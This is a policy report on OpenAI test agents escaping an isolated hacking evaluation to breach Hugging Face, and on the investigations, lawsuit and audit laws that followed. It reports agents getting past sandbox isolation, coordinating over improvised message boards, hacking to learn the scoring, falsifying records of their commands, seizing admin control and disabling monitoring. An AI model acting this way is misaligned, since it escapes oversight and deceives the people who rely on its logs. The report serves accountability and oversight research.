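In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI then published a long account of the failure and let outside researchers examine part of it, and in November California sued. With accounts from OpenAI, the researchers and the state, the attack is a good test of how well a developer answers publicly for a serious failure.

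### Who found out, and when

OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym in a computing environment that should have been cut off from the internet. It runs such tests with some safeguards switched off to measure how dangerous a model can be. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, agents began accessing the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

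A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, did the rest while running with reduced safeguards.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not know whose agent was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly admitted that its own models had carried out the attack. By then, Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

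OpenAI was slow to connect the attack on Hugging Face with the attack on its own systems. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of its monitoring tools raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that alert, staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

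OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack on Hugging Face but caught a separate attack six days after the first had ended.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI published a good deal of evidence against itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) picked out the most damaging part, which was that the company had missed several signs that its agents were getting out:

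- **26 May:** Agents in a training run got onto the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and going online when it should not have.
- **27 June:** An alert led responders to ExploitGym, where agents were leaving messages for each other. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and closed the gaps it had found.
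- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not see its significance. It accepts that with hindsight some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

By Pavlock and McCandless's criteria for a public answer, OpenAI's account was good on the results and the lessons learned but weaker on the standard and on who should answer. OpenAI attributes the advice of 27 June to "on-call response staff" and records that testing resumed on 7 July, but does not explain who approved resuming it or what would have justified a longer stop. These two decisions mattered most because a different choice on either date might have prevented the attack. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents,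 and put off the answer until the review was finished.

OpenAI's claims about its new safeguards are also hard to check. It wrote that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An outsider could test this by running the new monitor on the old records. If the claim is true, OpenAI could have had such a warning and didn't. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

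### METR's investigation

METR had most of those records, but its job did not include testing safeguards. On 29 July it agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

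METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because faults in the test made their tasks impossible. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

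Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it ran. These were all small experiments, and METR saw no agent use the technique to hide anything important. But developers, auditors and regulators rely on such records, so this is one of METR's most worrying findings.

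METR checked whether it had the full record. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders, and concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Any auditor could use the same method to check whether a company has left something out.

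Other limits were harder to overcome. METR could not run the prototype, because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack, and it could not search OpenAI's systems directly. It also had more material than it could read, so it gave much of the analysis to GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR said it could not rule out that the model had misled it.

The most serious limit was the scope. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the attack on its own systems on 19 July. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had barely discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures". He is right about the scope. METR explained the agents' behaviour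 very thoroughly but had agreed not to judge the people at OpenAI who were accountable for it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's text, except for the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have had much less reason to worry about this.

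METR thinks a full investigation would require more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants, including running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred earlier. The training data search might show whether OpenAI had trained the behaviour into the model, which would be more useful to know than what the agents wrote to each other in July.

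### California's complaint

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring.

They also allege that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to NPR, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not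 80 confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's wording makes them sound alike. To know how many resembled the attack on Hugging Face, readers would need the list of incidents and the definition of losing control used to compile it.

The state describes several other incidents. For example, it alleges that OpenAI's agents gained access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June and attacked databases of code that many other programs depend on.

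California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times dates a subpoena to September and International Business Times UK dates one to October. Both dates may be right, since the state refers to more than one subpoena.

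OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue doing so. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him describing an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with the problem, which included the technical and independent reports.

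Pusateri has a point about the industry, since Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed break-ins by their own systems. This is a good argument for rules that apply to every developer, but it does not answer the allegations that OpenAI misled the public or withheld evidence. In the statements these outlets quote, Pusateri did not dispute the figure of 80.

No court has tested the state's allegations. OpenAI may have had good reasons to redact what it sent, and the state's lawyers naturally describe its conduct in the worst light. But if the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain internal records and question OpenAI's staff under oath, which no outsider has yet done.

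| | OpenAI's report | METR's investigation | California's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | OpenAI's own records and staff | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and talks with nine researchers | Published reports and what OpenAI gave the state |
| **Period** | Mainly May to July | Mostly 7 to 13 July | The July attack, with incidents before and after it |
| **Explanation** | Models trying to solve a test got past controls that needed to be stronger | Agents, many with impossible tasks, worked together to cheat the scoring | A culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety |
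| **OpenAI's conduct** | Some early signals could have led to a faster response | Outside the agreed scope | OpenAI ignored or missed warnings and misled the public |

The three accounts mostly agree on what the agents did but disagree on how far OpenAI was to blame. They also differ partly on how OpenAI found out. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI says its own alert came first, on 19 July, and that it needed Hugging Face's help only to connect the two incidents. OpenAI's version is more precise, but it is a weak defence because Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before that alert.

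### Why the state relied on older laws

On the first page of the complaint, the state cites only the laws behind its unfair competition and public nuisance claims, not SB 53, and news reports of the suit describe no other claims. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could still use SB 53 indirectly by arguing that a breach of it made a practice unlawful. The state already alleges that OpenAI failed to follow "its own internal policies", and SB 53 imposes a similar duty to comply with a published safety framework.

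At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state under SB 53, according to Mission Local. His statement is consistent with the Act's definition of an incident, since nobody was hurt. A spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

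Snow reached this conclusion more than two weeks before METR published its findings. SB 53 covers some deception by models even when nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. METR found agents working out how to falsify their own records during a test of hacking rather than deception. The state might still decide that the law doesn't cover this, but the question was worth reconsidering once the evidence was public.

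The older laws also offer the state broader remedies. Under SB 53 it could seek only a civil penalty, but in this suit it is asking the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. However, these general laws do not specify what monitoring or isolation a developer must provide, so the court would have to decide afterwards what OpenAI should have done.

Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believes SB 1047, his vetoed earlier bill, would have covered the incident, but this is now impossible to prove. The bill would have required annual outside audits, which could easily have missed the warnings that appeared in May, before the July attack. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised a more basic problem at the August hearing, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since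 called for strengthening SB 53.

### What OpenAI promised to do next

OpenAI's technical report ends with a plan to improve security, monitoring, training and incident response. In September the company added a framework for disclosing incidents, and it has since adopted guidelines for writing safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Breaches of some of its promises would be much easier to recognise than breaches of others.

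| Undertaking | Could OpenAI clearly break it? | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the activity if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false | Yes, although staff are only "expected" to pause | Logs of alerts and shutdowns |
| Monitor the reasoning of every model that has access to tools | Not yet, because full coverage is a goal without a date | A list of all runs, showing which ones OpenAI monitored |
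| Run high-risk code only in isolated machines without internet access | Yes | The test environment itself, with permission to try to break out |
| Define how severe an incident must be before staff escalate it | Only after OpenAI has fixed the levels | The levels, and records of how staff applied them |
| Disclose incidents | Only if OpenAI defines an incident precisely | OpenAI's full internal list, or reports from the organisations affected |
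| Write a safety case before a frontier training run continues | Yes, if OpenAI records both dates | The dated safety case and the history of the run |

The rule on pausing is the best of these. On 27 June, staff looked at an alert, found agents using a shared service to get around their isolation, and let the test continue. The new rule would have required them to pause unless they could establish that the alert was false, which it was not. The rule also has a time limit, so an evaluator with the logs could find every case in which staff took 45 minutes or never paused, though nobody could do this from outside the company.

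Disclosure is the easiest promise for the public to check, because outsiders sometimes find out about an incident first, as Hugging Face did in July. Mission Local also mentions that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. A victim's report can prove that OpenAI left something out, but a lack of reports proves very little, since many incidents affect only OpenAI's own systems. The dispute over the 80 incidents would be much easier to settle if OpenAI published a numbered list with the date, severity and status of each one, and withheld only the details an attacker could use.

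Researchers at York have criticised the usual practice of writing a safety case after the model exists. Writing one for a training run is an advance on this. Its timing would be the easiest part to verify. Outsiders cannot tell when a training run starts, pauses or continues, but an embedded evaluator could. METR is already assessing the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it is well placed to confirm that a safety case existed before the run continued, if the terms of its assessment allow it to ask.

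Judging the quality of the safety case would be harder, particularly if it relies on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Johnson reports that METR told Congress many frontier companies mainly use AI for this monitoring, or simply instruct the model to behave. According to Associated Press, the complaint also refers to an October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A safety case that depends on monitoring should therefore include evidence that the monitored model cannot disable the monitor.

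### The decision not to release GPT‑6.1 Astra

OpenAI reportedly shelved the release of GPT‑6.1 Astra in the autumn, later saying this was because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The process seems to have worked here, since OpenAI gave up the commercial benefit of a new flagship model. But outsiders can't learn much from the reason it gave. To judge the decision, they would need to know which standard the model missed, by how much, and what result would allow OpenAI to release it later. If OpenAI does release the model, those facts would also make it much easier to check whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the standard.

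Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code requires a public explanation when a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous. The developer is therefore required to report less about that model than another developer would be about a safe model it released.

Withholding a model also does not make it harmless. The prototype behind most of the July attack was never going to be released.

### Why a duty that starts at release came too late

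Almost every reporting duty on frontier developers starts when they release a model or plan to. OpenAI neither released the prototype nor planned to, so it did not have to produce California's transparency report or the EU's model report on it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its policy for complying with both sets of rules, covers models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

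Two existing duties come closer. SB 53 requires OpenAI to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but outsiders can't tell whether those summaries covered the prototype. The Preparedness Framework requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI says that only a small number of its staff used the prototype, so the deployment was small by that measure. But METR reports that the ExploitGym runs launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. Rules should measure the scale of a deployment by how many agents are running and what they can reach, because counting users will miss activity like this.

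The attack also began in a safety test. Developers have to know what a model can do before deciding whether to release it, and the EU's code encourages outside testing of versions with the fewest safeguards. Stopping such tests would leave everyone less informed. But removing a model's safeguards to see how well it hacks is dangerous, and a developer should have to show first that the test environment can contain the model. OpenAI's system cards would have reported the results of tests like these, but the risk came from how OpenAI ran them.

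A simple rule could have triggered a report earlier. Suppose OpenAI had been required to tell a regulator within 15 days whenever its staff discovered that an agent had accessed the internet against the rules. Staff noticed this around 26 May, so the report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the regulator had done nothing with it, OpenAI would have had to describe the problem in writing to someone outside the company, and the staff who let the test continue on 27 June would have been dealing with a known failure instead of an isolated alert.

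## Laws and proposals that require independent audits

METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face only on terms that OpenAI accepted, and those terms excluded any judgement of OpenAI's safeguards. A law requiring audits could prevent the company from choosing the terms. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to pass such a law for frontier developers. California has so far regulated only the auditors, but in November its governor proposed requiring audits there too.

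### Why auditors would look inside the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes in detail what a thorough audit would involve. Brundage and colleagues argue there that auditors need confidential information because a developer's public products will reveal less and less about the risks. Developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards. As systems grow more complex, their final answers reveal less about how they work, and more capable models may deceive testers or underperform on purpose.

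Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor can be right about one model and still mislead everyone about the company's overall risk, which the paper calls an "abstraction error". This can happen in four ways:

- The auditor examines the best-known model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes its filters, tools or instructions after the audit, so people no longer use the system the auditor tested.
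- Each part is safe alone but the combination is not, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat causes harm through a long series of actions on a computer.
- The company protects its public service well but not the model's weights, and a thief can run a stolen model without any safeguards.

The first of these errors could have happened at OpenAI. An audit of its commercial models in June 2026 could have been accurate and still missed the research prototype that did most of the hacking in July.

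To avoid such errors, auditors would examine the company's models and software together with its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A large amount of unexplained computing could mean that the company has trained a model it did not mention. Knowing who wrote a document and what they stood to gain from its conclusion helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits. The paper is still frank about how badly audits have sometimes worked in other industries.

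### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion and what the audit could still have missed. It does not measure safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | What the auditor sees | A conclusion this could support | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents, usually over a few weeks | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
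| **AAL-2, moderate** | Some inner workings of the main systems, samples of training and testing records, full safety cases and interviews with staff, over months | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its rule for this release | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3, high** | Every model in full, safety-related internal messages, and major decisions as they happen, over several years | The company has made no secret training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
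| **AAL-4, very high** | Everything above, with tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to get around them | Methods of evasion that nobody yet knows about |

The imaginary developer described earlier reported blocking 97 per cent of harmful requests, then removed a filter before launch. An AAL-1 auditor might test the version with the filter and agree with the company's figure. An AAL-2 auditor has to check that the tested system is the one customers use, so they would probably find that the filter was missing. An AAL-3 auditor should learn of the decision to remove the filter when the company makes it.

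Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. So at the start of 2026, the best outside reviews had reached only the lowest level, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

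METR's access to Anthropic since October, including staff and internal systems, is probably close to what AAL-2 requires. But the AAL levels measure only what the auditor can know, and Anthropic's redactions in November left readers with much less information than METR had.

The paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These figures may be too low. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in its Hugging Face investigation, so computing alone could cost as much as the estimate for an AAL-1 audit. Even so, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue could easily afford a $1 million audit.

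### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The act follows California's SB 53 on most points, including the definition of a large frontier developer, but adds a requirement for independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

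From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess the internal controls it uses to comply. A company that reaches the revenue threshold later has 90 days to meet this requirement. The auditor must have proven competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer can presumably still pay the auditor an ordinary fee, since it has to hire one.

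The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The requirement to explain each deviation is the best part, because a company cannot hide many small failures behind a favourable overall finding. Levi and colleagues' list of the report's required contents does not include a level of assurance. Two audits could therefore reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work, and readers might not know.

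Lawyers disagree about what the public will see. Levi and colleagues write that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary within 30 days, and send the copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Crowell & Moring describe a duty to publish only a "high-level summary" and to give the state a copy of the report on request. Outsiders could use a redacted report to count the deviations and see where text was missing, but a high-level summary might reveal only that the company had substantially complied.

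The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to have the audit is a violation. The maximum for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost. A company that cared only about money could therefore skip its first audit and be no worse off than if it had paid for a thorough one, although bad publicity would probably deter it.

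Annual audits also lag behind the work they cover, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. They would add a review after each major release or serious incident, and monitor the software automatically. Illinois requires only the periodic review. An audit of OpenAI in April 2026 could not have found the escapes that began in late May, but it might have found that staff had no clear rule on how serious an incident had to be before they escalated it.

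The first reports will not appear before 2028. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers in the state to start hiring auditors in January 2026.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI, though neither requires developers to have an audit. From 1 January 2029, the first, AB 1405, will require anyone who sells or carries out audits of AI companies' compliance with state law to be registered with California's Government Operations Agency (Mondaq, 2026).

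Registered auditors may not take on a client if any interest, financial or otherwise, could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not audit their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the matters under audit. Their report must describe the results, the steps needed to fix any deficiencies, whether the client followed its internal safety standards, and the limits of the audit. They must also sign and date a statement on compliance and keep their records for ten years. The agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

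The description of limits could be very useful to outsiders if clients publish it. An auditor who could not interview staff or see a particular model would have to say so, and readers could then give the audit's conclusion less weight.

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary tier. An auditor that shows the agency enough expertise in assessing AI risks can become an "independent verification organisation" (a "verifier" in this report). If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit by a verifier "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq finds the exact meaning unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This possible legal advantage gives developers a reason to hire verifiers, but some may look for the most lenient one. Courts can discourage this by examining how thorough the audit was.

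According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 813 would have required a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, with minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced ones for safety. Under the law that passed, the agency sets criteria for the verifiers, which report each year to the agency and the Legislature on their own standards, methods and funding. The state can therefore judge a verifier's competence without deciding what a safe developer should do.

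Nine days later, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* brought some of the deadlines forward. The agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and set up the register by 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked for advice on four possible changes to the law:

- placing verifiers inside the laboratories of all large developers;
- having verifiers check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file;
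- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would test regularly;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover loss of control.

### The November proposals

The agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes much further than the laws Newsom had signed two months earlier. Four outside experts advised on it: Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. It would have the state itself set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

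UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a system in which the state would write standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verifiers would turn these standards into tests, assess each developer continually and give state regulators their unredacted findings. Those findings would depend on what the company allowed the verifier to learn. The published descriptions are less clear about what the public would receive.

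The governor's announcement and UA.News also differ on who would have to comply. The announcement refers to "all AI companies", while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. The second is more plausible, since few small companies could afford continual testing, but a bill would have to specify which companies it covers.

CalMatters reports several proposals to make auditors more accountable. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or technical skill, and would consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which auditors could check against the company's hardware records.

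Officials would also get the power, which California lacks today, to stop a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court.

None of this is law. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In the statement CalMatters quotes, Becerra commits to "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" but does not mention audits. California legislators have already removed audits from one frontier AI law, and they could do so again while passing the rest of the package.

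| | Who must have an audit | The standard | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | The Act's duties, including the company's own framework | The developer | The state and the public, with redactions or in summary |
| **California AB 1405** | Nobody, but auditors must register | Whichever state law the audit covers | The client | The client, unless another law requires more |
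| **California SB 813** | Nobody | Standards and methods the verifier uses | The developer, if it wants an audit | The client; the state gets a yearly report on the verifier |
| **November proposals** | Developers of advanced models, at least | Baseline standards set by the state | Developers pay fees, but the state might choose | State regulators, without redactions |

The federal government addresses outside assessment only through the voluntary White House accord, so a company can still set the terms of its own assessment, as OpenAI did with its four assessors.

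### When the client pays

Publicly traded companies must hire an outside firm to audit their accounts, and Illinois has now adopted a similar requirement for AI safety. Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine very sensitive information without making all of it public. But auditors may fail when they depend on their clients. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as catastrophic failures of auditors who got most of their revenue from a few large clients.

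The usual safeguard, banning fees that depend on the result, isn't enough because an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the client to hire it again next year. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". METR needs access from the companies even though it does not need their fees.

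Another safeguard is to limit how much an auditor earns from any one client. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A specialist firm that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need seven clients to stay below 15 per cent and eleven to stay below 10 per cent. So few companies train frontier models that hardly any specialist could find enough clients, and one that did would be auditing most of the industry. A large accounting firm could easily meet the limit, but it would have less of the technical skill needed and might also want to sell the same companies other services.

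Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that would set standards, inspect finished audits and could withdraw an auditor's credentials. They acknowledge that conflicts of interest have continued in financial auditing despite the board's oversight. They also cite research showing that audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings. AB 1405 partly reflects this research by requiring a signed statement.

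Having the state assign auditors is a better remedy because it removes their reason to please the companies they audit. A company could not replace a harsh auditor with a gentler one, and the auditor would get its next assignment from the state. Illinois's emergency management agency can already charge large developers a share of the cost of running the Act, and the state could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. Auditors might then want to please state officials, who could be under pressure to protect an important local industry, so someone outside the agency should be able to inspect its assignments and the finished audits.

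California's experts also suggested funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. The surcharge would make every audit a little more expensive, and it would not make auditors more independent, because the companies they audit would still pay them.

### The shortage of auditors

Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, defended the audit requirement by pointing to a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, and to international accounting firms that could do the work. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes him and reports that legislators delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028. The extra year should help, but his description is optimistic, since even METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has only six people at Anthropic.

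Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models best own shares in the companies that make them or recently worked there. Under AB 1405, a safety researcher who left OpenAI last month would have to wait almost another year to audit work they had been responsible for. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor would hold no direct stake in the company, but recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors if they disclosed any shares they held.

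Subcontracting would also let a large accounting firm manage an audit while specialists tested the models. Many of the first audits will probably work this way, since no single organisation has experts in biology, hacking, machine learning and corporate governance. But the accounting firm could sign conclusions it cannot judge, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod reports it had not read. AB 1405 makes this somewhat more likely by treating licensed accountants in good standing as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements, which don't test whether they understand AI. Illinois requires the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier safety, which is a useful protection if the state enforces it.

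The shortage of auditors is a good reason to introduce audits gradually, starting with the few largest developers, but not a good reason to wait, because firms have little incentive to train auditors until someone is required to hire them. A state could require AAL-1 in the first year and AAL-2 later, as long as each report included its level.

### Audits against a weak standard

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company did not write, but Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI has no universally accepted audit criteria that are detailed enough to use. Illinois's reference to generally accepted auditing standards does little to provide such criteria, since those standards cover how to gather and weigh evidence but not how much risk a developer may take.

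An Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a company followed the framework it published. Vague promises are hard to audit and enforce, so a company that narrowly missed a strict target could get a worse report than one with weak safeguards and a vague framework.

The public tends to believe that a financial audit rules out fraud, while auditors claim much less. Auditors call this misunderstanding the "expectations gap". Readers could easily take a finding that an AI company "substantially complied" to mean that its models are safe. Brundage and colleagues add that financial auditors sometimes focus so much on procedure that they miss problems in the company as a whole. Cullen's witnesses said the same about railway audits.

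An audit against a weak standard can still establish whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether the released model was the one it tested, and whether anyone overruled the safety staff. Outsiders cannot learn any of this from a system card. Auditors can also report that a promise was too vague to check, which would put pressure on companies to write more specific ones. When a company refuses access without a good reason, the paper recommends that auditors draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can.

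The November proposals address the problem by having the state write the baseline. Newsom's September order had asked about a much weaker arrangement, in which each verifier would decide whether a standard was adequate. Verifiers competing for clients would then have had a reason to accept low standards. A state baseline avoids this, but California would have to keep it current as the technology changes and resist pressure to make it as vague as the companies' own frameworks. The agency could reduce both risks by setting some requirements that do not depend on the latest models, such as having the auditor confirm before release that the company tested the same version it plans to sell.

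## Writing a deployment duty that outsiders can check

If a legislature or regulator does not want auditors to rely on each developer's own framework, it has to write at least part of the duty itself. The duty can set requirements for the methods developers use, the results they achieve or how they manage risk, and developers can get around each kind in a different way.

### Rules, goals and management duties

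*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three kinds of regulation. A technology-based rule requires a particular method or equipment. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum level of emissions, and lets the company choose how to reach it. Management-based regulation requires the company to plan how it will achieve a public goal. The paper studies examples of this last kind in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

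Prescriptive rules, outcome goals and management duties could all apply to a model that can help with cyberattacks. A prescriptive rule might require every developer to screen requests with a particular type of filter. An outcome goal might require developers to block 99 per cent of harmful requests by any means they choose. A management duty would require them to assess the risk, write a framework and follow it, which is roughly what SB 53 and the EU's code require.

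A prescriptive rule is easy to check, but a developer can satisfy it without making anyone safer. For example, the developer could install a required filter but set it so loosely that it blocks almost nothing. Prescriptive rules can also miss a hazard, as Britain's offshore regulations did before the Piper Alpha disaster.

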